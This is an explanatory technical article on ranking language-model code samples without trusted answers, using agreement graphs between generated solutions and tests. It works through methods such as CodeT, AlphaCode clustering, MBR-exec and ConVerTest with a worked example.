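# Graph-based ranking of model outputs without trusted reference answers

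## Ranking solutions when neither the solutions nor the tests can be trusted

Graph-based ranking chooses among several outputs that a language model has produced for the same task when no trusted answer exists to check them. It records which outputs agree with which, treats the record as a graph (a set of points, or vertices, some of which are joined by lines, or edges), and ranks the outputs by their position in it. Computer programs are the most convenient case. The model writes several candidate solutions to the same programming task and several generated tests, each an input paired with the output that a correct program should return. Running every solution on every test shows which solutions agree with which tests. The ranking is label-free, meaning that it uses no trusted answers, tests or human judgements when choosing.

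### Why sample many solutions and pick one

Language models sample their text at random, so the same prompt can yield a different program on each attempt, and a model that fails at first often succeeds later. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested their model, Codex, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and 70.2% had at least one correct program among 100 samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) called the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves "coverage", and found that it kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from GitHub repositories, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to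 56% with 250.

These figures are for models from 2021 and 2024, and they all assume that someone can tell which sample is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues state explicitly that the score for 100 samples is what an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests would get by picking the best sample. The user of an autocomplete tool has no oracle and wants to see one suggestion. As a substitute that takes little compute, they picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. For Codex-S, a version with further training on standalone functions, this raised the share of solved problems from 37.7% to 44.5%, while the oracle reached 77.5%.

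The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can get much wider. On a sample of problems from the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they picked the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers), accuracy barely improved. The larger of the two gains was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

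### Missing tests, and tests that are wrong

Good tests make it easy to choose a solution, since one can run the candidates and keep one that passes. But tests take time to write and maintain, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider it unrealistic in *CodeT* to expect users of a coding assistant to supply them for every problem. Competitive programming is a special case because its problem statements include worked examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *GenX* that AlphaCode, a well-known system for such contests, relies on those examples to discard thousands of wrong solutions, but more realistic programming requests don't include them.

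A mature test suite does not fully solve the problem either. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, replaced human commits with model-written ones, reran the projects' test suites, and then manually inspected 212 commits. The study's conclusion is that a model's failure to fix a bug or add a feature may go unnoticed because the suites lack the relevant test. This is unsurprising, since developers often write the test for a new feature along with the feature.

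A model can write the tests as well as the solutions, but its tests are also untrusted outputs, and many are defective. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only about 40–50% of the generated tests were usable. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 72.1% of 14,320 generated-test entries compiled, ran and qualified for further analysis. The two studies used different tools and criteria, so the higher figure is little evidence that test generation has improved.

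Most of these failures are harmless for ranking. A test that does not compile is easy to detect and can be dropped without knowing the right answer. The dangerous tests are those that run but assert the wrong output. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* counted 623 entries with a wrong oracle (the part of a test that states the expected result), about 4% of the total. Finding them required an existing implementation whose behaviour could be compared with the tests. Code coverage, the share of code that a test executes, would not have exposed them, because the code may run before the assertion fails.

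Oracles can be wrong for reasons other than misreading the task. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) reports a manual review of sixteen oracles, half from StarCoder and half from GPT-4o. Some rejected correct code because the model asserted more than necessary or had too little information about what the code was for. GPT-4o also overcomplicated comparisons, in one case using an assertion meant for arrays where a plain equality check would do. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the errors can be mundane.

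Wang and colleagues distinguish three situations. With a trusted solution, one can run the generated inputs through it and correct any wrong expected outputs. With enough trusted tests, one can filter the solutions. With neither, one can only run the solutions and the tests against each other. Developers often have a trusted solution when they train a model but not when the model is used. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a trusted solution to verify the generated tests during training. At inference it has none, and it picks the candidate that passes the most tests from a common pool.

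Some methods try to generate the missing reference answers. ALGO, one of the techniques compared in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), prompts the model for a slow brute-force program and uses its outputs as the expected ones. A brute-force program is easier to get right than a fast one, but nobody has checked it, so the problem is still circular. As *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, judging code requires reliable tests and judging tests requires reliable code, but neither is available.

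### A small example

Take the task of returning the second-largest distinct value in a list. A model writes five solutions. A and B are correct. C and D sort the list and take the second-last item, which goes wrong when the largest value occurs twice. E returns the minimum. The model also writes four tests:

- t1: [1, 2, 3] gives 2
- t2: [5, 5, 3] gives 3
- t3: [4, 4, 1] gives 1
- t4: [7, 7, 2] gives 7

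The last one is wrong, since the distinct values are 7 and 2 and the answer should be 2. Running everything against everything gives this table, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

| Solution | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the pass matrix. It has a row for each of the *n* solutions and a column for each of the *m* tests, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 exactly when solution *i* passes test *j*. A and C have different results on t2, t3 and t4. Rejecting t4 is circular, because it requires knowing that A's output for [7, 7, 2] is right and C's is wrong, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

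The same table can be drawn as an agreement graph, with the five solutions on the left, the four tests on the right, and an edge for every 1. Each edge connects a solution to a test, so the graph is bipartite. It has twelve edges: A and B each connect to t1, t2 and t3, C and D each connect to t1 and t4, and E connects to t2 and t3. Among the tests, t1 has the most edges, with four, while t4 connects only to C and D.

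Centrality measures how well connected a vertex is. The simplest version counts edges, so a solution's score is the number of tests it passes, which is 3 for A and B and 2 for the others. Another version weights each pass by the number of solutions that pass the same test. A and B then get 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, while C and D get 4 + 2 = 6 and E gets 3 + 3 = 6. Both versions rank the correct solutions, A and B, first despite the bad test.

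The ranker's only input is the table, which doesn't show which solutions or tests are correct. Suppose the task were instead to return the second-last item of the sorted list, duplicates included. Then C and D would be the correct solutions, t4 would be a good test, and t2 and t3 would be wrong, but every entry in the table would stay the same. Any scoring rule that uses only the table must therefore give the same ranking for both tasks, so if it is right for one, it is wrong for the other.

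The table also doesn't show that E passes t2 and t3 by luck. Those lists contain only two distinct values, so the second-largest is also the smallest. Without t1, E's row would be identical to A's. The table also doesn't show whether A and B were written independently or one was copied from the other.

### The two assumptions

The matrix fits more than one account of what is correct, so every method needs an assumption from outside the matrix to choose between them. Each method assumes, in some form, that correct outputs agree with each other and incorrect ones mostly disagree.

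The first half of the assumption is close to true by definition when each input has a single right output. Two correct programs then return the same output on every valid input, and both pass every correct test. In the graph, an edge connects every correct solution to every correct test, like the six edges between A and B and tests t1, t2 and t3. This half is less reliable for a task such as "return any prime factor", where two correct programs can return different factors and a test that expects one particular factor will fail some correct programs.

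The second half is the assumption that wrong outputs should scatter, because there are many ways to be wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that two incorrect solutions seldom agree by chance. E fits this assumption, but C and D share a mistake, and t4 contains the same one. Two more tests with the same error would give C and D four passes against three for A and B.

### Held-out evaluation and pass@k

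Researchers need trusted answers to check whether a ranking method picks correct solutions. They usually use a benchmark's unit tests and keep them from the method until it has made its choice, which is called held-out evaluation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also removed the example inputs and outputs from the problem statements, so that the model would not see real tests while writing its own.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* chosen solutions is correct by the held-out tests. If the choice is random, and *c* of the *n* samples for a problem are correct, then

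$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that all *k* picks land among the *n* − *c* incorrect samples. In the example, *n* is 5 and *c* is 2, so pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. It is tempting to take the observed success rate *p* and compute 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> instead, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. Here it would give 0.64 for pass@2.

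A selector is a rule that takes a pass matrix and returns the solutions it rates most likely to be correct. Its picks are not random, so Sun and colleagues define pass@k for a ranking as the probability that a correct solution appears among its top *k*, with ties broken at random. Ranking by pass count puts A and B on top, so its pass@1 in the example is 1, against 0.4 for a random pick. Coverage limits what a selector can achieve, because ranking cannot help when no sample is correct. With one of the Codex models on HumanEval, Chen, Zhang and colleagues started from a pass@1 of 33.5% and a pass@100 of 77.4%, so a selector choosing from 100 samples could raise pass@1 by at most 43.9 percentage points.

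### Where the idea comes from

Scoring things by who endorses them is much older than language models. *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) traces the idea to chess. In 1873 the player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed refining tournament scores by giving each player the sum of the scores of the opponents he had beaten, and then repeating the step. Edmund Landau objected in 1895 that the ranking depended on the number of repetitions. He asked instead for scores that the step leaves unchanged apart from their overall scale. In modern terms, these scores form an eigenvector of the table of results. *Axioms for Centrality* (2013) recounts how John Seeley arrived at a related measure in 1949 from "I like him" relations among a group of children. In 1991 Phillip Bonacich ranked people and groups simultaneously from a table of who belonged to which group, which has the same form as a pass matrix.

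These measures became famous for ranking web pages. PageRank, which Google originally used to rank search results, scores a page by the scores of the pages that link to it. HITS, which Kleinberg published in 1999 in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, gives every page a hub score and an authority score. Good hubs link to good authorities, and good authorities have links from good hubs. Because each score depends on the other, HITS updates them alternately. Kleinberg also found that simply counting links can rank irrelevant pages highly. For the query "java", the most-linked pages included two relevant sites, but also advertisements for Caribbean vacations and the home page of Amazon Books.

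These methods also build on voting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a procedure that samples many chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most common final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that different sound arguments lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to produce diverse errors. These are the same two assumptions as above. Voting is simple for mathematics problems because their final answers are short and easy to compare. Voting over programs requires running them, because two programs can differ in every line and still compute the same function.

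## Building the agreement graph: samples, tests and edges

### How many solutions and tests to sample

The example has five solutions and four tests, but published experiments mostly use far more. For their method CodeT, Chen, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of short crowd-sourced Python problems. They sampled only 50 on APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites, to save computation, and 1,000 on CodeContests, whose competition problems are much harder. For the HumanEval tests, they prompted the model another 100 times per problem and kept the first five well-formed tests from each response, for a maximum of 500. This yielded an average of 391 tests per problem for code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model they used, but only 56 for CodeGen, an open model whose responses contained a lot of noise.

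In *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) sampled 200 solutions and 100 tests per problem from GPT-3.5-Turbo for their method, MPSC, and 500 tests for the methods they compared it with. Sun and colleagues reused this pool in 2026, so some recent comparisons of ranking rules use outputs from a fairly old model.

Some newer methods need much less. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) used 25 programs and five starting inputs per problem. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) generated an average of 17 to 19 tests per problem, depending on the model, for LBPP, a set of 161 hand-written Python problems.

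The gains from adding tests shrink quickly. On HumanEval, a single answer from code-davinci-002 was correct for 47.0% of problems. CodeT raised this to 56.5% with 10 tests per problem and to 65.8% with up to 500, so the first 10 tests accounted for about half of the total gain.

The samples also have to differ from one another. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token. At zero, the model would write nearly the same program every time, so agreement among the copies would mean nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used 0.8, which is fairly high. When they varied the temperature for one Codex model, higher values increased both the share of problems with at least one correct solution and the share for which CodeT picked a correct one.

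Solutions and tests can come from the same model or from different ones. CodeT normally uses one model for both. In one experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept the solutions from four weaker models but used tests from code-davinci-002. Pass@1 rose by 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points for the two other Codex models and by 6.2 to 15.9 points for CodeGen and InCoder, another open model. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from better tests and how much from tests that no longer shared the weaker model's mistakes. Separating these effects would require tests from a different model of about the same quality.

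### Writing the tests without seeing the solutions

CodeT's prompt for generating tests contains the problem description and the function's header, with `pass`, Python's "do nothing" statement, as the body. After this come a comment with an instruction to check the function's correctness and, at the end, the word `assert`, which the model continues with an input and an expected output. The prompt contains no candidate solution.

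This matters because a test written from a program tends to record what the program does. If a model saw solution C and had to write a test for it, it might well trace the code and write that [7, 7, 2] gives 7. C would pass and the graph would gain an edge, but the edge would only show that C agrees with itself. Taherkhani and colleagues call this a "circularity of error". They add that working from the description also suits test-driven development, where the tests are written before the code.

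Solutions and tests can share errors even when the model writes the tests without seeing the solutions. CodeT assumes that the two are independent samples given the problem, but a model that misreads the description once can misread it again when it writes the tests. The wrong test t4 could have arisen this way without the model seeing C.

Researchers remove worked examples from problem descriptions to make the evaluation fair, but somebody who just wants the right program is better off leaving them in. On HumanEval, CodeT's pass@1 with code-davinci-002 was 74.8% with the original descriptions and 65.8% with the examples removed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to real tests that the model could copy from the original descriptions.

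### Edges from expected outputs and edges from equal outputs

The pass matrix keeps only passes and failures and throws away the outputs themselves. For the example, they are:

| Input | A and B | C and D | E | Expected by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1: [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| t2: [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| t3: [4, 4, 1] | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| t4: [7, 7, 2] | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

A pass edge joins a solution to a test when the solution's output equals the expected output in the last column. Two solutions can also be joined directly when they return the same output for a test's input. These edges don't use the expected output, so an error in it doesn't affect them.

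Test t4 expects the wrong output, so in the pass matrix it wrongly counts in favour of C and D and against A and B. Its input, [7, 7, 2], is still useful because A, B and E return 2 on it while C and D return 7, which separates A from C. The input would still separate them if t4 expected a value that no solution returns, such as 5, but t4's column in the pass matrix would then be all zeros and couldn't separate any solutions.

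Liu, Xue and colleagues, in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, build their method, DS3, on edges of this kind. They had reason to distrust expected outputs: across five models, they rated only 33% to 49% of the generated HumanEval tests as semantically correct. The weight of the edge between solutions *i* and *j* is the share of the *m* inputs on which they agree:

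$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{both run on input } k \text{ and return the same output}]$$

In the example, A and B have weight 1, A and E have 3/4, A and C have 1/4, and C and E have 0.

The drawback of equal-output edges is that they ignore the tests' expected outputs, which contain errors but are a second source of evidence about the right answer. Suppose the model had written four solutions like C and only one like A. A would be nearly isolated, and the correct expected outputs of t2 and t3 could not raise its rank.

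Experiments give mixed results on which edge is better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reimplemented a method from AlphaCode that groups solutions with identical outputs and picks from the largest group. On HumanEval with code-davinci-002, it reached a pass@1 of 55.1%, against 65.8% for CodeT. Liu and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction with GPT-3.5-Turbo's solutions, where equal-output edges alone gave 79.88% and CodeT gave 78.05%. However, DS3 gives credit for partial agreement and cleans up its programs first, so neither comparison isolates the choice of edge.

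Equal-output edges also suit fewer tasks. They fail on tasks such as "return any prime factor", which have several right answers. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, who also group programs by output, exclude programs that take no input, return nothing or behave randomly.

### Finding inputs that separate solutions

Both kinds of edge depend on inputs that expose differences between programs. In the example, only t1 separates E from A. Liu and colleagues found that generated tests for HumanEval executed about 86% of the lines in the candidate programs but only about 62% of the branches (the alternative paths a program can take at a condition). Two programs that differ only in an untested branch look identical. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported branch coverage of over 96% for four of their five models, so the share of branches that generated tests miss is uncertain.

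ExPairT-LLM searches for the missing inputs. It first groups the programs by their outputs on the starting inputs, then has a language model compare the groups' outputs in pairs to choose one group. It then asks the model whether two programs in that group are equivalent and, if they aren't, for an input on which they differ. The method runs both programs on the proposed input to confirm the difference, then splits the group and repeats the process. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return the length of a string, and a program that always returns 6 is correct on "Banana" but not on "Apple".

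On HumanEval, searching for distinguishing inputs raised pass@1 by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Using a language model to suggest these inputs is fairly safe because each suggestion is checked by execution, so a bad one wastes a query but cannot split a group wrongly. There is no such check when choosing between the groups' outputs.

### Specifications as a third kind of vertex

A test describes the right behaviour on one input, while a specification describes it for all inputs, usually without giving a method for computing the answer. Huang and colleagues prompt the model to write specifications as two short Python functions: a pre-condition that checks whether an input is valid, and a post-condition that checks whether an output is acceptable for that input.

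For the second-largest value, the pre-condition could be that the list contains at least two distinct values. The post-condition could be that the output is in the list and exactly one distinct value there is larger. This is easy to check without sorting.

MPSC's graph has solutions, tests and specifications as its vertices, with edges only between outputs of different kinds:

- A solution and a test have an edge of weight 1 if the solution passes the test.
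- A test and a specification have an edge of weight 1 if the test's input satisfies the pre-condition and its input and expected output together satisfy the post-condition.
- A solution and a specification have an edge whose weight is the share of sampled inputs on which the solution's output satisfies the post-condition. By the paper's formula, inputs that violate the pre-condition count as satisfied.

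On the four inputs of the example, the specification above has edges of weight 1 to A and B, 3/4 to E and 1/4 to C and D. It also connects to t1, t2 and t3 but not to t4, because no value in [7, 7, 2] is larger than 7. A weaker post-condition that only required the output to be in the list would be useless here, because every solution and every test would satisfy it.

Specifications are also untrusted outputs, and models often get them wrong. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on HumanEval, 68% of the solutions, 64% of the tests and 46% of the specifications were correct. On MBPP, tests were the least accurate, at 35%, compared with 54% for specifications. This may explain why specifications helped more on MBPP. Removing them from MPSC, which scores vertices by spreading scores along the edges, lowered pass@1 by about 1 percentage point on HumanEval and 3 points on MBPP. Removing the tests lowered it by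 5 points on HumanEval and 1 point on MBPP.

### Cleaning up solutions and tests

Some outputs are so clearly broken that they can be discarded before scoring. DS3 does much of this by static analysis, which examines code without running it. For each solution, it finds the longest block of valid Python and discards anything after it, such as an unfinished function. It then keeps only the function that the task asks for and the definitions that function needs. This saves some programs from crashing on irrelevant text at the end.

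For each test, DS3 finds the call to the target function, extracts the arguments and checks them against the function's signature, which lists its parameters and their types. It rejects arguments that don't fit, removes duplicate inputs and ignores the expected output.

A program that crashes on every test has no pass edges, so leaving it in the pass matrix does little harm. But with equal-output edges, all the crashing programs will appear to agree with each other if the code that builds the graph treats two error messages as equal outputs. DS3 avoids this by requiring both programs to run successfully.

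Other clean-up steps have had little effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that on hard problems the model often wrote trivial programs that return their input or a constant. These made up about 9.2% of solutions on CodeContests, but removing them raised pass@1 only from 2.1% to 2.7%. Removing exact duplicates had small and inconsistent effects. On HumanEval, with one of the weaker Codex models, removing duplicate solutions raised pass@1 from 44.5% to 46.9%, while removing duplicate tests instead lowered it to 42.2%.

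### Tests that every solution passes, or none

Sun and colleagues remove every test that all solutions pass or all solutions fail, since such a test cannot help order the solutions. Removing these tests doesn't affect a ranking by pass count, because every solution's count changes by the same amount, but it can affect rankings that use other rules. Suppose a rule multiplies the number of solutions in a group by the number of tests they pass. A group of four solutions that pass two tests scores 8, and a group of two solutions that pass five tests scores 10. If we add three tests that every solution passes, the scores become 20 and 16, which reverses the order.

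When no solution passes a test, the expected output is usually wrong, but the test may be valid and every solution wrong. For example, C and D both pass t1 and t4 and fail t2 and t3. If the model had sampled only these two programs, filtering would remove all four tests, including t2 and t3, which correctly show that neither program works.

Leaving these tests out does not make the ranking worse, because there was no correct solution to find, but it removes a warning that all the sampled solutions may be wrong. It therefore seems sensible to exclude the tests from the score but keep a record of them, and to treat a large number of them as a reason to sample more solutions. One can also keep their inputs for equal-output edges.

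Tests that some solutions pass are harder to judge. Sun and colleagues argue against filtering by correctness, because a wrong test can still be useful if correct solutions pass it more often than incorrect ones. This cannot happen when every input has exactly one right output, since every fully correct solution fails a test with a wrong expected output. It can happen for inputs the task doesn't cover. For example, a test that gives [4, 4] and expects `None` is strictly invalid, because the list has no second-largest distinct value. But if A returns `None`, B raises an error and the other three return 4, the test still favours a correct solution.

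### ConVerTest: filtering tests with a chosen solution

Taherkhani and colleagues use agreement mainly to get a good test suite. Their method, ConVerTest, starts from the task description and works as follows:

1. The model writes a varied set of test stubs, each with an input and a function call but no expected output.
2. The model completes each stub several times. ConVerTest parses the completions, groups those that are equivalent apart from names and formatting, and keeps the most common one.
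3. Separately, the model drafts a solution, writes questions that probe the draft, answers them and revises the code if it finds a fault. It repeats this to produce several candidate solutions.
4. ConVerTest runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of solutions, and takes one solution from the best group.
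5. It keeps the tests that this solution passes and discards the others.

Separating the first two steps lets the model think of unusual inputs. If it had to work out the answers at the same time, it might favour easy cases.

In the example, the group of A and B scores 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2, the group of C and D scores 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8, and E scores 2. ConVerTest would choose A or B, discard t4 and keep the three correct tests.

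Taherkhani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5-mini and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, on LBPP and on BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks involve many software libraries. They called a test valid if a trusted implementation passed it. When the models wrote whole tests in one go, 35% to 70% were valid. With stubs and voting, the range was 51% to 77%, and after the final filter it was 84% to 91%. Gemma, the weakest test writer, gained most from the filter, which raised its share of valid tests on BigCodeBench-Hard from 51% to 90%.

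The filter also discarded between 4% and 11% of the valid tests, but line coverage and the share of planted bugs that the tests caught each fell by at most 2 percentage points. How many valid tests the filter discards depends on how good the solutions are. When the researchers skipped the questioning and revision in step 3, the share of valid tests that Qwen3-Coder's pipeline kept on LBPP fell from 93% to 81%.

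The researchers also examined a sample of 100 invalid tests. The most common fault, at 28%, was requiring behaviour that the description didn't specify. Another 19% called a library or function wrongly, 15% were based on a misunderstanding of what the function should do, and 12% came from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. The filter should catch most of the wrong calls, since a correct solution is unlikely to pass those tests. Misunderstandings and unclear descriptions are more dangerous because the solutions may contain the same errors.

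The filter can make such an error worse. If two more tests shared t4's mistake, C and D would form the best group. ConVerTest would then keep t1 and the three wrong tests and throw out t2 and t3, raising the share of wrong tests from one half to three quarters.

### The cost of running everything

Filling in the pass matrix takes *n* × *m* program runs. With 200 solutions and 500 tests, that is 100,000 runs per problem, or 16.4 million for the 164 problems of HumanEval. Chen, Zhang and colleagues stop each run after 0.1 seconds. If every run took that long, one problem would need nearly three hours on a single processor core. Most runs on simple problems finish much sooner, and they can all run in parallel because they are independent. For software that takes minutes to build and test, a matrix of this size would be impractical.

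Equal-output edges need no additional runs. They come from comparing the stored outputs of the solutions on each input, which takes little compute. DS3 made 41.8% to 61.4% fewer runs than CodeT by first cleaning up the solutions and removing bad or duplicate inputs. For a matrix of 100,000 entries, a reduction of that size would leave roughly 39,000 to 58,000 runs.

Huang and colleagues count 35,000 edges for MPSC, from 200 solutions, 50 specifications and 100 tests:

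$$200 \times 50 + 50 \times 100 + 100 \times 200 = 35{,}000$$

They compare this with 100,000 for CodeT, but the comparison somewhat favors MPSC, because each of the 10,000 edges between a solution and a specification is an average over several inputs and so takes several checks.

ExPairT-LLM starts with 25 × 5 = 125 runs, but on HumanEval it also made an average of 25.7 queries to a language model per problem. Whether that is cheaper depends on the price of a query and how long the programs take to run. The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to use fewer tests. With 100 solutions, CodeT's 10-test setting takes 1,000 runs, compared with about 39,000 for the full set of tests from code-davinci-002.

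## Scoring by counts and clusters

The simplest scores use only a solution's direct connections in the agreement graph, which are the tests it passes and the other solutions that behave the same way. They differ mainly in whether they rely more on the tests or on the solutions.

### The pass count

The pass count of solution *i* is the sum of its row in the pass matrix, whose entries are *e<sub>ij</sub>*:

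$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} e_{ij}$$

Graph theorists call this edge count degree centrality. In the example, it is 3 for A and B and 2 for the others.

When solutions are scored by the number of tests they pass, each test counts equally and the other solutions don't affect the score. This makes sense when the tests are mostly right. *B⁴* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) mentions code translation as one such use, where researchers ran automatically generated tests to filter out bad translations. Translation has the advantage that the original program can supply the expected outputs.

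The pass count is riskier when a model writes the tests, and Chen, Hong and colleagues worked out when it fails. They assume that at least one solution is correct, and that correct solutions pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. An incorrect solution passes each correct test with probability θ<sub>1</sub> and each wrong test with probability θ<sub>0</sub>, independently of everything else. They prove that the chance of picking a correct solution by pass count approaches 1 as the number of correct tests grows, if θ<sub>1</sub> is below 1, but approaches 0 as the number of incorrect solutions grows while the tests stay the same.

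The second result means that sampling more solutions can make the choice worse. The researchers set θ<sub>1</sub> to 0.4, θ<sub>0</sub> to 0.1 and the share of correct tests to 30%, based on measurements of CodeGen's outputs on HumanEval. With 30 tests, a correct solution passes 9 and an incorrect one passes 5.7 on average. They estimate that an incorrect solution has about a 5% chance of passing at least 9. The chance that at least one incorrect solution does so is about 34% when there are 8 of them and about 98% when there are 80.

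### AlphaCode: clustering by output

AlphaCode ignores expected outputs and relies on agreement among the solutions. As *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes it, the system handles a contest problem as follows:

1. The model samples up to a million programs.
2. AlphaCode discards every program that fails the worked examples in the problem statement, which removes about 99% of them.
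3. A second model, trained for this purpose, writes more test inputs from the problem description.
4. AlphaCode runs the remaining programs on these inputs and puts programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
5. It submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of 10 submissions.

The clustering uses no labels, but the procedure as a whole does, because the worked examples are trusted tests. The generated inputs don't have to be valid, because an invalid input can still reveal a difference between two programs.

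Clustering raised the share of CodeContests test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6% for a 41-billion-parameter model with 100,000 samples per problem. For a 1-billion-parameter model on the validation problems, it made no real difference with 1,000 samples (12.4% without it and 12.2% with it) but raised the share from 24.2% to 28.4% with a million. These gains are only weak evidence that the largest cluster is usually right, because with 10 submissions, clustering also helps by keeping the system from submitting ten versions of the same program.

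In the example, the clusters are A and B, C and D, and E alone. The first two tie at two solutions each.

### MBR-exec: choosing the lowest expected error

Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, reached almost the same rule from decision theory. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks the output with the lowest expected error instead of the one with the highest probability. Since the right answer is unknown, it measures each output's error against the other samples. Their method, MBR-exec, selects the program

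$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p \in P} \sum_{q \in P} \ell(p, q)$$

where *P* is the set of sampled programs. The loss ℓ(*p*, *q*) is 0 if the two programs return the same output on every test input and 1 otherwise. A program that crashes counts as different from all the others, including those that also crash.

With this loss, a program's total is the number of programs outside its cluster, so programs in the largest cluster have the lowest total. In the example, A, B, C and D each have a total of 3, and E has 4. MBR-exec breaks ties by choosing the program that the model gave the highest probability.

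Shi and colleagues also tried a soft loss, the share of inputs on which two programs differ. This breaks the tie in the example, giving A and B a total loss of 1.75 each and C, D and E 2.5 each. E is wrong, but it agrees with A and B on most inputs, which lowers their loss. In graph terms, the soft loss ranks solutions by the total weight of their equal-output edges. On MBPP, the researchers found no significant difference between the two losses, but they had at most three inputs per problem, which leaves little room for partial agreement.

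Most of the MBR-exec experiments used one test input per problem and solutions from the Codex model code-davinci-001. On Spider, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, MBR-exec with 25 samples gave the right result for 63.6% of questions, compared with 50.8% for a single greedy answer, where the model always takes the most probable next token. An even simpler rule, which discards queries that fail to run and takes the most probable of the rest, did better than MBR-exec. Much of the benefit of running the code on Spider may therefore have come from detecting crashes rather than from measuring agreement between results.

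*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several newer selection methods are special cases of MBR, even though their papers don't mention MBR. The methods differ in what they count as an error, which in a graph means they differ in how they weight the edges.

### CodeT: multiplying solutions by tests

CodeT uses both sources of evidence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues based it on RANSAC, a 1981 algorithm for fitting a model to data with many outliers. RANSAC guesses a model from a few randomly chosen points, counts how many other points fit it, and repeats this to find the guess with the most support. CodeT can likewise start from a randomly chosen solution and a test it passes, but with a few hundred solutions it is easy to check every possibility:

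1. Run every solution on every test.
2. Group the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. Each group, together with those tests, forms a consensus set.
3. Multiply the number of solutions in the set by the number of tests.
4. Return any solution from the set with the highest score. To return *k* solutions, take one from each of the top *k* sets.

In the example, the set with A and B scores 2 × 3 = 6, the set with C and D scores 2 × 2 = 4, and E's set scores 1 × 2 = 2. Each score is the number of edges in the consensus set. Every edge of the agreement graph belongs to exactly one set, so the scores add up to 12, the number of edges in the graph.

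A HumanEval problem shows why the number of solutions matters. The task is to detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six programs only checked for a withdrawal and passed 255 generated tests, while the 79 correct programs passed 248. Ranking by tests passed alone would select one of the six, but CodeT also counts the programs that pass the same tests, so it selects one of the 79.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the consensus sets by the number of solutions alone and by the number of tests alone. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, pass@1 was 55.9% using the number of solutions, 58.4% using the number of tests and 65.8% using CodeT. With the weaker code-cushman-001, the figures were 41.2%, 29.9% and 44.5%. Ranking by the number of tests was worse than taking a single greedy answer from that model, which scored 33.5%.

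Adding solutions helps CodeT only under a condition that Chen, Hong and colleagues derive from the same assumptions as before. Let *p* be the probability that a sampled solution is correct and *q* the probability that it falls into a particular wrong group. With many solutions and a fixed set of tests, the correct group beats the wrong one if

$$p \times (\text{tests the correct group passes}) > q \times (\text{tests the wrong group passes})$$

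As the number of solutions grows, the chance that the wrong group wins approaches 0 if this inequality holds and 1 if it is reversed. For A's and C's groups in the example, the inequality is 3*p* > 2*q*, so the correct program can be somewhat rarer than C's mistake and still win.

### Why CodeT uses a square root

In its reported experiments, CodeT replaced the number of solutions with its square root, as does ConVerTest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues justify this by comparing a group of one solution that passes five tests with a group of five solutions that pass one test. They consider the first group more likely to be correct, but multiplying the number of solutions by the number of tests gives both groups a score of 5. With the square root, the first group scores 5 and the second about 2.2.

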